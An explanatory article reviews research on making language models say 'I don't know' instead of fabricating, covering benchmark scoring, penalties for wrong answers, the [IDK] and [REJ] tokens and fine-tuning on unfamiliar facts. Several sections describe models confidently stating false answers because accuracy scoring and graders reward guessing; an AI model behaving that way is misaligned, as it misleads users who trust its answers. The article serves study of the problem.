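# Methods for making language models abstain instead of fabricating answers

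## What abstention is and why language models guess

A language model is a computer program that continues text one small piece at a time. Developers train it first on a huge body of writing, then on examples and feedback that teach it to respond to questions. When a question goes beyond what the model has learned, it often answers anyway, in the same tone as when it is correct. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all of them wrong.

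Fabrication is commonly called hallucination, which OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* defines as plausible but false statements from a language model. "Fabrication" is a more literal word for a substantive answer that is false or unsupported but presented as known. Abstention means declining to answer because knowledge or evidence is missing, usually with "I don't know" or similar words. A model that always abstained would never fabricate, but it would be useless. The hard part is getting a model to abstain on the questions it would get wrong while still answering the rest.

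### What counts as abstaining

Safety refusal looks much like abstention. A model that declines to explain how to make a nerve agent does so because the answer would do harm, whether or not the model could give it. Abstention depends on whether the model has enough information to answer, and Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two for that reason in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*. A simple count of declined requests mixes them together.

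Hedging differs from abstaining because it still gives the reader an answer. "I think it was 1962, but I'm not sure" and "1962 (70% confident)" both put 1962 in front of the reader. Researchers judge numerical confidence by calibration, which is how well stated confidence matches actual success. About 70% of the answers a model gives at 70% confidence should be right. A well-calibrated model can still fabricate. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that a model could be wrong every time and have no calibration error if it attached 0% confidence to each answer. Stated confidence can inform a decision to abstain, such as withholding every answer below 70%, but someone still has to make that decision.

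Models can lack an answer for different reasons. Some questions, such as who will win an election in 2090, are ones nobody can answer. Nguyen and colleagues test for this with KUQ, a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) made up of questions with no definitive answer. In other cases, the user supplies a text that does not contain the answer, such as a contract with no termination date. The benchmark SQuAD 2.0 pairs passages with questions they do not answer, and Nguyen and colleagues also use MuSiQue questions with a needed document missing. Other questions have a known answer that the model never learned. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies only this last kind.

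The last kind is the hardest to build training data for, because the labels have to come from testing each model. One model may know the birthplace of a minor composer while another doesn't. Labels for whether a passage answers a question can be reused for every model, since they depend only on the passage and the question. A method that learns to spot unanswerable questions may therefore not help with unfamiliar ones.

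### How a model scores an answer against "I don't know"

A model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every position in the text it computes a long vector of numbers, the internal state, and each layer of the network revises that vector. After the last layer comes the output layer, which holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary, the token's output vector. The model multiplies the final internal state with each output vector, entry by entry, and adds up the products. The result, plus a constant in some models, is the token's raw score, or logit:

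logit of a token = (its output vector) · (final internal state) + constant

To turn logits into probabilities, the model raises the number e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of the results for all tokens. For example, if the only possible tokens after a question about a birthday are "March" with a logit of 3, "June" with 2, and "I" (the start of "I don't know") with 1, their probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. The program picks the most likely token or draws one at random in these proportions, adds it to the text and repeats the process. If the logit of "I" rises from 1 to 3.5 and the others stay the same, its probability rises to 55%, and abstaining becomes the most likely opening.

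Nguyen and colleagues took the highest logit among tokens that begin an ordinary answer and subtracted the highest logit among tokens that begin an abstention. Across ten models, the sign of this difference matched whether the model went on to answer or abstain in 97.6% of cases. The difference also separated answerable from unanswerable questions with a mean AUROC of 0.81. (AUROC is the probability that a score ranks a random case of one kind above a random case of the other, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.) Yet on 27% of the unanswerable questions the difference still favoured answering, even though the model's internal state carried information that something was missing. According to their analysis, the parts of the network that favour answering act in earlier layers, while those that favour abstaining act later and often too weakly.

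The route from training to the user runs like this:

training data → weights → internal state, layer by layer → output layer → finished answer → user

An engineer can step in at any point along it.

| Point on the route | What the engineer changes |
|---|---|
| Training data | The examples or rewards the model learns from, for instance questions paired with "I don't know" |
| Weights | The stored numbers that training has produced, either through further training or by a direct edit |
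| Internal state | The vector at some layer, while the model is running |
| Output layer | Output vectors or logits, or the vocabulary itself, with a new token that stands for missing knowledge |
| Finished answer | Nothing in the model; an external gate shows the answer or withholds it |

These approaches overlap because new training data works by changing the weights. A prompt that tells the model it can say it doesn't know changes the model's input, and therefore its internal state, without changing the weights.

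Activation steering is the usual way to change a model's internal state directly. A researcher records the state at one layer for two groups of questions, such as those on which the model abstains and those it answers, and subtracts the average state for the second group from the average for the first. The resulting vector points from answering toward abstaining. While the model runs, the program adds a multiple of this vector to the internal state, and the later layers use the changed state. If the multiple is too small, nothing changes, and if it is too large, the model abstains on every question or produces garbled text. The weights don't change, so the effect ends when the vector is no longer added. Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier work in which interventions on such directions changed how models abstain, but their own results suggest that some interventions have little effect. When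 they multiplied the output of the abstention-promoting parts of the model by a thousand, unsupported answers hardly decreased.

### Why training on true text still produces false answers

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024), Kalai and Vempala argue that pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict the next token of ordinary text, would produce fabrications even if the training text contained no false sentences. Mistakes on the internet, the obvious explanation for fabrication, would therefore not be the only cause. Papers from 2025 and 2026 extend this argument.

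The proof compares writing with sorting. Take a pile of statements, half of them true ones from the training text and half false ones picked at random, and sort the valid from the invalid. Any language model can do this job: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible false statements. Writing |V| for the number of valid ones, Kalai and colleagues prove that

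error rate in generated text ≥ 2 × (error rate in sorting) − |V|/|E| − δ

The two subtracted terms are usually small. In the question-answering version of the theorem, one term is the ratio of valid answers to wrong ones. For a birthday, the valid answers are the right date and "I don't know", and there are 364 wrong dates, so the ratio is 2/364, or about half a percentage point. The other term, δ, compares the share of training text above the cut-off with the share of the model's own output above it. A small δ means the model is calibrated in a weak sense. Pretraining drives δ toward zero, because a model with a large δ could improve its predictions just by rescaling its probabilities.

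Two kinds of sorting error lead the model to generate false statements. In the first, a false statement falls above the cut-off. The model then produces it with a probability of more than 1/|E|, while the sorting task gives it a weight of half of 1/|E|, which is where the factor of 2 comes from. In the second, a true statement falls below the cut-off. A calibrated model puts about as much total probability below the cut-off as the training text does, but each true statement there can take only a small part of it, and the rest goes to false ones.

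A model will therefore write falsehoods wherever it could not tell true from false. Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays follow none. For such arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues derive a lower bound on how often a pretrained model fabricates from the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose fact occurs exactly once. The bound builds on Alan Turing's idea that if a fifth of the facts in a sample occur only once, roughly a fifth of the next batch will be facts not in the sample. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a pretrained model should fabricate on at least about 20% of birthday questions. The full theorem subtracts corrections for the number of wrong answers, the sample size and δ. With a hundred million training examples and perfect calibration, these corrections lower the bound from 20% to about 18%.

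The theorem's lower bound on the error rate holds even if the training corpus contains many examples of "I don't know". A pretrained model imitates how often people in its corpus admit ignorance, but the gaps in their knowledge have little to do with the gaps in the model's. Because the bound depends on this imitation, it does not prove that fabrication is inevitable, though some writers have claimed it does. A lookup table that answers a fixed list of questions and otherwise prints "I don't know" never fabricates, but it is badly calibrated as a model of language, as the theorem implies any error-free model must be.

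### Why tests keep the guessing alive

The second half of the argument explains why some fabrication survives even though developers do a good deal to reduce it after pretraining. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with a 1% chance of being right is worth 0.01 points on average and an abstention is worth 0, so any guess that might be right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found this kind of scoring in nine. The exception, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which an unhelpful reply may get 3 or 4 and a fair reply containing some fabrication may get 5 or 6.

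They also compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

o4-mini gets more questions right than GPT-5-mini, but it also gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. When the researchers told both models that only right answers counted, GPT-5-mini stopped abstaining and got 21.8% right, against 20.2% for o4-mini. When it was abstaining, GPT-5-mini had given about six fewer right answers and about 56 fewer wrong ones per hundred questions.

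The remedy is a penalty for errors, an old idea from school examinations. Choose a threshold t between 0 and 1. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). If the chance of being right is p, the expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Multiplying this by (1 − t) gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p − t. Answering is therefore worthwhile only when p is greater than t.

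| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score at p = 0.6 | Expected score at p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5/0.5 = 1 | +0.2 | +0.6 |
| 0.75 | 0.75/0.25 = 3 | −0.6 | +0.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.9/0.1 = 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

(The 2025 paper gives the middle penalty as 2, an error corrected in the 2026 version.) A model with an 80% chance of being right should answer under the first two rules and abstain under the third. Giving abstentions a credit of t and wrong answers zero leads to the same choices, and the same scoring can be used as a reward in training.

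Penalties for wrong answers have existed for decades. Kalai and colleagues add that the question itself should state the penalty, which they call an open rubric, and that the well-known benchmarks should adopt this practice, since developers give little attention to separate tests for hallucination. A good model would then guess when there is no penalty for errors and abstain when the penalty is high. Vempala proposes this behaviour in the talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate* and calls it behavioural calibration.

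A test of the idea on four models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, used a simple safeguard in which the model generates two answers, checks whether they agree, and abstains if they don't. Under ordinary scoring, the safeguard made every model look worse. GPT-5 fell from 49% right to 42%, even though its score with a penalty of 1 for each error rose from 0.05 to 0.28. When the question included the scoring rubric, the safeguard helped at every penalty, including zero. The result at zero is a bit generous, because there the safeguard became a different procedure that picks the better of two answers. Without the safeguard, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better to abstain on every question, even though the penalty was stated in the question.

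### Objections

*Innovation* (2026) observes that Kalai and Vempala's original framework defines a fact as whatever the source of the training documents contains. Under this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates exactly when it states something absent from Wikipedia, even if the statement is true. The 2025 paper avoids this problem by assuming error-free training text and counting plausible falsehoods directly. The bound then holds under either definition, since a false statement cannot appear in a corpus of true ones.

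One-off facts may account for only a small part of hallucination. The 2026 LessWrong post *Paper close reading: why language models hallucinate* doubts that purely random facts are the cause, and notes that people also call algebra slips hallucinations, though no knowledge is missing there. The 2026 paper partly concedes the point. Scholars' publications appear on many web pages, so few of them are singletons, yet models have been notorious for inventing references. The resulting floor on the error rate is near zero, which is consistent with these fabrications but doesn't explain them. The paper attributes such cases to poor models, meaning networks that store titles less reliably than a database would.

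The same post proposes a rival cause: the people and models who grade answers during training reward convincing falsehoods because they can't always spot them. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) similarly argues that human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers, and that reward models built on their ratings inherit this preference. This seems right, though it adds a second cause more than it refutes the first. It also makes penalties for wrong answers less effective, because they apply only to errors the grader catches. If the grader marks one in five wrong answers as correct, a penalty of 3 makes guessing worthwhile once the chance of being right reaches 69%, instead of the 75% the designer intended.

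The post's author also asks why, if developers train for benchmarks and benchmarks reward guessing, the leading models fabricate less while their scores keep climbing. When the author put the birthday question to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3, both said they did not know. Kalai and colleagues agree that fabrication rates have fallen substantially. They would have to reply that accuracy scoring slows progress and that good methods can overcome this with some loss of headline accuracy. GPT-5-mini fits that description, though OpenAI released it despite the lower accuracy. The experiments establish that accuracy scoring penalizes a safeguard, but there is little evidence that any developer has dropped one for that reason.

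The paper also acknowledges that people seldom state a penalty when they ask a question, so a test that always states one differs from ordinary use. A model might learn to follow the rubric and still misjudge the stakes when nobody states them.

### Measuring errors against lost answers

Abstention is part of selective prediction, the study of systems that may decline to predict. In 2010 Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener gave a formal account of selective prediction for classifiers. A selective system has two parts, one that makes predictions and one that decides for each input whether to accept the prediction. Coverage is the share of inputs the system accepts, and risk is the error rate among those. Lowering risk generally reduces coverage, by an amount that depends on how well the second part decides which predictions to accept.

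In this example, a model would get 60 of 100 questions right and 40 wrong if it had to answer them all. Four versions of the model differ only in when they abstain. Over-abstention here means abstaining on a question the model would have got right.

| Version | Right | Wrong | Coverage | Fabrication rate (all questions) | Accuracy on answered questions | Over-abstentions | Score at penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
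| Always answers | 60 | 40 | 100% | 40% | 60% | 0 | −60 |
| Abstains mostly where it would err | 55 | 15 | 70% | 15% | 79% | 5 | +10 |
| Abstains on half, at random | 30 | 20 | 50% | 20% | 60% | 30 | −30 |
| Abstains mostly where it would be right | 22 | 18 | 40% | 18% | 55% | 38 | −32 |

Random abstention halves the fabrication rate without any skill, as shown by accuracy on answered questions, which stays at 60%. The last version is worse than random. It fabricates on fewer questions than the random one, but its answers are less trustworthy than those of the model that never abstains. The fabrication rate also depends on the denominator. The second version fabricates on 15% of all questions and 21% of those it answers.

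Over-abstention is hard to measure because nobody sees the answers a model withholds. Zong and colleagues let the model answer or abstain, then ask for its best guess after each abstention. They can then count how many of its correct answers, including the forced guesses, it gave the first time, though some forced guesses will be right by luck.

Their figures for GPT-5-mini on PopQA, a test of obscure facts, show the same pattern as the invented ones. With no special instructions, the model answered 97% of the questions, and 53% of its answers were wrong. When told to say "I don't know" if uncertain, it answered 29%, and 22% of those answers were wrong, but it gave only 47% of the answers it would have got right. With the same instruction, a smaller model, Llama-3-8B, answered only 0.2% of the questions. The researchers' own prompt requests a confidence figure, states the payoffs for right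 answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and adds some principles about truthfulness. With this prompt, GPT-5-mini answered 56% of the questions, got 36% of those wrong and gave 81% of the answers it would have got right.

Zong and colleagues' more elaborate prompt scores higher than the plain instruction, 0.44 to 0.35, on their summary measure, which weighs errors caught against right answers kept. Under the penalty rule, however, both prompts score about 16 points per hundred questions at a penalty of 1. At a penalty of 3, the plain instruction scores about 3 points and their prompt loses 24.

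## The [IDK] token, a vocabulary entry for missing knowledge

A prompt can only draw on the words for ignorance that a model already has, and those words have other uses. For example, "I" can open either "I don't know" or "I think it was March". *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* measures abstention by pooling 17 such openings, including "Sorry", "Unfortunately" and "Beyond". An engineer can raise the scores of ordinary tokens like these without further pretraining. In *I Don't Know*, Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024) instead added a new token, [IDK], which stands only for missing knowledge, and changed the pretraining loss so that the model learns when to predict it. Their procedure, IDK-tuning, needs only ordinary text, without questions, answers or labels.

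### How the loss moves probability to [IDK]

The researchers add an [IDK] token to the vocabulary of a pretrained model, fill its vector with random numbers, and continue pretraining. At each position, the gold token is the one that appears in the text. Ordinary pretraining puts 100% of the target on the gold token, and the loss (the number that training tries to reduce) is −ln p(gold), where p(gold) is the probability the model gave that token.

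IDK-tuning changes the target whenever some other token has the highest probability. Part of the target then moves to [IDK]:

loss = −(1 − λ) ln p(gold) − λ ln p([IDK])

λ = Π × (1 − p(gold) / p(top))

Here p(top) is the probability of the model's first choice, and λ is the uncertainty factor. Π is the upper limit of λ. Cohen and colleagues set Π to ½, so [IDK] never gets more than half of the target probability.

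Suppose a text gives an obscure composer's birthplace as Graz, while the model assigns 50% to Vienna, 20% to Graz and 1% to [IDK]. Then [IDK] gets a target probability of λ = ½ × (1 − 0.20/0.50) = 0.3, Graz gets the remaining 0.7, and the loss is 0.7 × 1.61 + 0.3 × 4.61 = 2.51. If λ is held constant during the training step, training changes each token's logit in proportion to its target probability minus its current probability.

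| Token | Probability | Push in ordinary pretraining | Push in IDK-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graz | 0.20 | 1 − 0.20 = +0.80 | 0.70 − 0.20 = +0.50 |
| [IDK] | 0.01 | 0 − 0.01 = −0.01 | 0.30 − 0.01 = +0.29 |
| Vienna | 0.50 | 0 − 0.50 = −0.50 | 0 − 0.50 = −0.50 |
| All others | 0.29 | −0.29 | −0.29 |

The model still learns about Graz, though more slowly, and it also learns that [IDK] is a reasonable prediction in sentences like this one.

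When the top choice is the gold token, λ is zero and the loss gains a term that discourages [IDK]:

loss = −ln p(gold) − ln(1 − p([IDK]))

If the model puts 60% on "France" and 5% on [IDK] after "Paris is the capital of", the loss is 0.51 + 0.05 = 0.56. Ordinary pretraining would push the [IDK] logit down by 0.05, and the second term of the loss doubles that push.

[IDK] can become the most likely token even though the gold token always keeps at least half of the target, because the gold token varies from sentence to sentence while [IDK] stays the same. Suppose the model can't predict the birthdays of 365 people, one born on each date, and each date is a single token. Once [IDK] has 10% of the probability and the dates share the rest equally, λ is about 0.49 for every person, so [IDK] gets 49% of the target each time. Each date gets the other 51% for only one person, an average of 0.14% across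 all 365. The probability of [IDK] therefore rises toward one half, far above that of any date.

The name "uncertainty factor" is a little misleading. λ measures how far the gold token's probability falls below the top token's, so it is largest when the model is confidently wrong. It is 0.49 when the model puts 95% on a wrong token and 1% on the gold token, but only 0.17 when it puts 3% on the top token and 2% on the gold one, a much more uncertain prediction. Giving confident errors a larger λ may be the better behaviour, since they probably do more harm.

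### Training text and factual tests

Cohen and colleagues trained on a random sample of The Pile, a large public collection of text, with its copyrighted books removed. Their largest model, Mistral-7B-v0.1, has about seven billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They trained it for 1,024 steps, each on 256 passages of 4,096 tokens, or about a billion tokens in all. They also tuned Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, using passages half as long, and BERT, an older model that fills in hidden words.

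The main tests were TriviaQA, PopQA and three parts of LAMA, a collection of simple facts. GPT-4 turned the TriviaQA and PopQA questions into sentences to complete, so "Where was Michael Jackson born?" became "Michael Jackson was born in". The next token then has to begin the answer, which is the easiest situation for a method that works on next tokens. In a conversation, the reply might open with "The" or "He" and give the fact later.

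The paper reports precision, recall and F1. Precision is the share of answered questions that the model gets right, and recall is the share of all questions that it gets right. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Dividing recall by precision gives coverage, the share of all questions that the model answers. The share of all questions that Mistral got right is therefore recall, the share it got wrong is coverage minus recall, and the share it responded to with [IDK] is one minus coverage.

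| Test | Right before tuning | Wrong before | Right after tuning | Wrong after | [IDK] after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA Google-RE | 48.1% | 51.9% | 40.6% | 16.5% | 42.9% |
| LAMA T-REx | 71.2% | 28.8% | 65.5% | 8.5% | 26.0% |
| LAMA SQuAD | 45.8% | 54.2% | 44.3% | 17.2% | 38.5% |
| TriviaQA | 52.0% | 48.0% | 52.0% | 19.7% | 28.3% |
| PopQA | 35.5% | 64.5% | 20.5% | 5.7% | 73.8% |

Wrong answers fell by more than half on every test. The number of right answers did not fall on TriviaQA, but it fell by 42% on PopQA, which asks about obscure facts. The paper describes the loss of knowledge as small, which is fair for TriviaQA and SQuAD but not for PopQA, where F1 also fell, from 35.5 to 32.5. But F1 gives little credit for avoided errors. With a penalty of 1 point for each wrong answer, the PopQA score rises from −29 to +15 points per hundred questions.

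BERT abstained even more often, answering only 8% of the questions in the SQuAD part of LAMA after tuning. Its precision rose from 9.5% to 80.2%, and its recall fell from 9.5% to 6.4%.

### Comparison with cheaper methods

A model that abstains often will usually have higher precision, so comparing [IDK] tuning with other abstention methods matters more than comparing it with the untuned model. Cohen and colleagues tested three other methods. With a confidence threshold, the model withholds its answer if the probability of the first token is below a cut-off chosen on separate data. With P(True), the model judges whether its own answer is true. Semantic entropy involves sampling several answers and grouping them by meaning. In the version they tested, the model answers only if one group contains more than half of the samples.

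These are averages over the same five tests for Mistral:

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 50.5 | 50.5 | 50.5 |
| Ordinary pretraining on the same text | 50.8 | 50.8 | 50.8 |
| Confidence threshold | 68.0 | 39.7 | 49.2 |
| P(True) | 56.4 | 45.4 | 50.2 |
| Semantic entropy | 73.1 | 44.3 | 54.1 |
| IDK-tuning | 76.4 | 44.6 | 55.0 |

The second row rules out the explanation that the model improved because it read more text. IDK-tuning clearly beats the confidence threshold and P(True). Its lead over semantic entropy is much narrower, and more than half of the difference in precision comes from PopQA. The researchers couldn't afford to repeat the training with different random seeds, so gaps of a point or two could be due to chance. Semantic entropy requires no training, but the model has to produce several answers to every question instead of the one an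 IDK-tuned model needs.

*Do small language models know what they don't know?* suggests why sampling whole answers does so well. This 2026 paper describes a half-billion-parameter Qwen model that chose a wrong option, D, with almost no uncertainty about the token, yet five samples gave D, A, B, D and C. Five draws at 99.9% confidence would nearly always agree, so the samples presumably came from a different setting. Still, the example fits the paper's broader finding that small models assign nearly 100% probability to the tokens of wrong answers, which makes a cut-off on token probability useless.

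On a second group of tests, most of them multiple choice, IDK-tuning raised Mistral's average precision from 28.2% to 48.8% but lowered its recall from 28.2% to 20.8%, a loss of about a quarter of its right answers. Some of those right answers may have been lucky guesses, since 28% is close to the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions.

### What holds the training together

If [IDK] fully replaces the target whenever a prediction is wrong, training collapses and the model puts most of its probability on [IDK] everywhere. The limit Π and the extra term for right predictions are meant to prevent this. To test each part, Cohen and colleagues counted how often the tuned Mistral predicted [IDK] on questions the original model got wrong (the intended behavior) and on questions the original model got right (over-abstention).

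Raising Π helped the model catch more errors but slightly increased over-abstention. Using a fixed λ instead of one that depends on the probabilities increased over-abstention and caught few additional errors. Leaving out the extra term had a similar effect. The experiments therefore support all three parts of the design, at least for one model.

The two smallest Pythia models, with 70 and 160 million parameters, failed in another way. Before training, their probability for [IDK] was so small that the computer rounded it to zero. Because the loss contains −ln p([IDK]), this made the loss and the weight updates enormous. The models drifted toward giving every token the same probability, and at its worst, the 160-million-parameter model predicted no tokens correctly. Both partly recovered but stayed well below their original level. The 410-million-parameter model avoided this failure, although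 its initial probability for [IDK] was less than five in a billion.

This looks like a problem with the starting values rather than a general limitation of small models. Cohen and colleagues suggest choosing a better initial vector for [IDK] or giving it a small boost at the start, but they didn't test either. Among the models that trained normally, recall and F1 rose steadily with size up to seven billion parameters, while precision rose only a little.

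### Knowledge lost and knowledge withheld

A drop in recall can mean that the model lost facts during training or that it now withholds them. The researchers read 200 of the tuned Mistral's wrong completions, 40 from each test. In 68.5% of them, the tuned model gave the same wrong answer as the original, and in 6.5% it gave a different wrong answer. In another 9%, it missed a question that the original had answered correctly. In the remaining 16%, it wrote something like "unknown" or "mystery".

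The tuned model gives wrong completions on about 13.5% of all questions, averaged over the five tests. If 9% of those are damaged answers, the damage affects roughly one question in a hundred. Average recall fell by six points, so most of the lost answers seem to be over-abstentions, which a model more willing to answer might still give. The true fabrication rate is also slightly lower than in the table above, because the paper counts the 16%, which are "unknown" in words, as wrong answers.

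To test general language ability, Cohen and colleagues had the model summarize legal documents, online posts and technical specifications, and scored each summary by its overlap with a reference summary. The scores fell slightly, from 17.5 to 17.2, from 14.1 to 14.0 and from 37.2 to 36.9. However, the researchers told the program to ignore [IDK] during this test because the token was likely to appear somewhere in a longer text. The scores therefore show that the model can still write when it isn't allowed to abstain, but they don't measure how well it writes with [IDK] switched on.

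### Wording, facts and long answers

The summarization test points to a deeper problem with the loss, which treats a prediction as wrong whenever it differs from the next token in the text, even if the predicted word isn't false. Suppose the text reads "She put the keys on the piano", and the model gives "table" a probability of 20% and "piano" 1%. Then λ is 0.475, higher than in the example of the composer's birthplace, even though no knowledge is missing and many words could sensibly have ended the sentence.

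The ratio keeps λ small in the common case where the model slightly prefers a synonym. If a text has "big" and the model prefers "large" by 55% to 45%, λ is only 0.09. Open-ended passages are harder because dozens of continuations are possible and any one of them has a low probability. In Hasso Plattner Institute's *What if AI admitted its weaknesses?*, an interview with the two lead researchers, Dobler similarly says that some questions have several correct answers and creative writing has no fixed right or wrong, so a commercial system would have to cover many situations that the method doesn't yet handle.

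Researchers call the spread of acceptable continuations aleatoric uncertainty and a gap in the model's own knowledge epistemic uncertainty. One way to separate them appears in *Token-Level Uncertainty-Aware Objective for Language Model Post-Training* (2025). The procedure runs the model 100 times on the same text, each time with a random tenth of its internal units switched off, and compares the predictions. If every run splits evenly between "table" and "piano", the uncertainty lies in the language. If half the runs are sure of Vienna and the other half are sure of Graz, it lies in the model. The formula is

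epistemic uncertainty = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the predictions

where entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. In the first case both terms equal 1 bit, and the difference is zero. In the second, the average prediction has an entropy of 1 bit and the single predictions have none, so the difference is 1 bit. A hundred runs per position would be costly over a billion tokens. Cohen and colleagues propose something simpler for future work, which is to apply the new loss mainly where the next token is a name or a similar piece of factual content.

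Long answers create further problems. In "The composer moved to [IDK] in 1871", the token marks a missing place, but the date may still be invented. [IDK] also appears only in the training targets, never in the text the model reads, so training gives the model no practice in continuing after it. In a biography with twenty facts, one of them unknown, a program could stop at the first [IDK] and discard the whole answer, losing the nineteen known facts, or it could ignore the token and print the next most likely word, which brings back the guess.

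*What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) argues that deciding token by token whether to refuse forces a trade-off with accuracy. It trains its own "I don't know" token in fine-tuning and finds that placing the token after the complete answer works better than placing it first. The model has already written its guess by then, so other software has to hide the guess for the system to abstain fully.

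### What became of the method by 2026

In follow-up work on what IDK-tuning does inside a model, *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty*, Cohen, Fahn and de Melo (2025) trained simple classifiers at every layer to predict from the model's internal state whether its answer would be right. They used 16 sets of questions. The directions that predicted errors on one set were often nearly at right angles to those for another, and a classifier trained on one set often performed close to chance on another. The model may therefore represent uncertainty about arithmetic differently from uncertainty about a birthplace, although [IDK] is used for both.

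The three researchers argue that IDK-tuning draws these signals together. They report that, averaged over all 16 sets, the classifiers for the tuned Mistral were more accurate and peaked at an earlier layer. Their table supports, at best, the weaker claim that the tuning makes errors easier to detect for some kinds of question. When the best layer is chosen separately for each set, the classifiers for the tuned model are more accurate than those for the original on only seven of the 16, and mean accuracy falls from 68.9% to 67.3%. Accuracy rises from 74.7% to 82.9% on PopQA but falls on TriviaQA and both programming tests.

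*Catch Your Breath* (Galashov, Jones and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, uses a "don't know" token to request more computation rather than to abstain. Each time the model predicts the token, it gets another step of computation before it commits to the next word, but it must answer at the last step. The loss rewards accuracy at the moment of answering, so the model gains by waiting only if a later step is likely to do better. Galashov and colleagues call the [IDK] loss heuristic because it needs several safeguards against constant abstention, which their own loss does not need. They also raised the token's starting probability so that the model would learn to use it, much as Cohen and colleagues had suggested for the small Pythia models.

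With up to three extra steps per token, their Gemma3-4B model reached a perplexity of 10.13, compared with 10.36 for the usual way of training with pauses and 10.67 without pauses. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.) This is evidence that a model can learn to recognize when it isn't ready to predict. The result doesn't test abstention, because the model never declines to answer, and extra computation can't supply a fact it never learned.

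A common objection is that methods of this kind require extra training. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) raises it, adds that these methods may not carry over to other models and tasks, and proposes a method that needs no training. Cohen and colleagues also list the amount of training as a limitation. A billion tokens is little compared with the trillions used to train a current model, but it is a lot for a university laboratory. In *Alleviating Hallucinations from Knowledge Misalignment in Large Language Models*, Huang, Feng and colleagues (2025) used nearly the same loss in fine-tuning, which needs far less text.

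Cohen's later work on pretraining does not use the token. For *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026), Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues replaced the names in the training text with placeholders, so that the models learned language but few facts about particular people or places. They wanted the models to rely on documents supplied by a search tool. Their three-billion-parameter Llama model answered only 3.8% of LAMA questions from memory, against 40.3% for an ordinary model trained on the same amount of text. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, a 1.7-billion-parameter version scored 44.9% with retrieved passages, against 35.7% for its ordinary counterpart, and abstained on 19% of questions instead of 11%. When the researchers gave these models extra training in abstention, they used the sentence "I don't know the answer" instead of a special token.

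IDK-tuning therefore remains a promising result from one research group. The 2025 study of internal states reused the group's tuned Mistral, and the work at Google DeepMind and in fine-tuning changed either the token's purpose or the training stage, so none of these studies repeats the original experiment. Cohen and colleagues present later fine-tuning as one of the method's advantages, but the 2024 experiments did not test whether a tuned model still uses [IDK] after being trained into a chat assistant.

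## The [REJ] token and refusal tokens learned in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can make fabrication worse, because the training answers often contain facts the model did not learn in pretraining. Suppose a model has read nothing about Javier Alva Orlandini, and the training answer calls him a Peruvian politician. The model can lower its loss only by learning to state something it has no grounds for, and it may then do the same when a user asks about someone else. Huang and colleagues designed their [REJ] token to reduce this effect.

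### How unfamiliar facts lead to fabrication

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, measured the effect on PaLM 2-S, a Google model. They used ten different prompts to collect 170 answers to each question, and called a fact unknown if no answer was right. Then they fine-tuned copies of the model on mixtures with different shares of unknown facts.

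The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. After five to ten passes through the data, when its score on separate questions peaked, it had learned few of them and they had done almost no harm. After 50 passes it had memorized them all. A copy trained only on unknown facts got 95.6% of the best-known test facts right at its peak and 55.8% at the end. Across all the mixtures, a simple formula fitted the test accuracy well:

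accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known facts learned / all examples) − 8.3 × (unknown facts learned / all examples)

If the model learns unknown facts that make up a tenth of the training set, its accuracy drops by about 0.8 points. Stopping training early, removing the unknown facts, and replacing their answers with "I don't know" each avoided most of the loss in accuracy.

Gekhman and colleagues also found that performance fell on types of questions absent from the training set. For instance, training a model on the locations of unfamiliar places could make it worse at answering who founded a company. They took this as a sign that the model had learned a general habit of giving answers it had no basis for.

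In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) instead attribute the decline to new facts disturbing the stored facts that most resemble them. They first reproduced the decline in Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models, where accuracy on well-known facts fell about 15 points from its peak. Then they taught a model the countries of invented places. One set of places had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", and the other had random codes. With a million invented places, accuracy on real places fell by 39 points for the name-like set and by at most 4 for the codes, although the model learned both sets perfectly. If the cause were a general habit of guessing, both sets should have done similar harm.

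*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) supports the same conclusion, reporting that learning new facts weakens a model's attention to the key names in a question and that this effect spreads to similarly worded questions.

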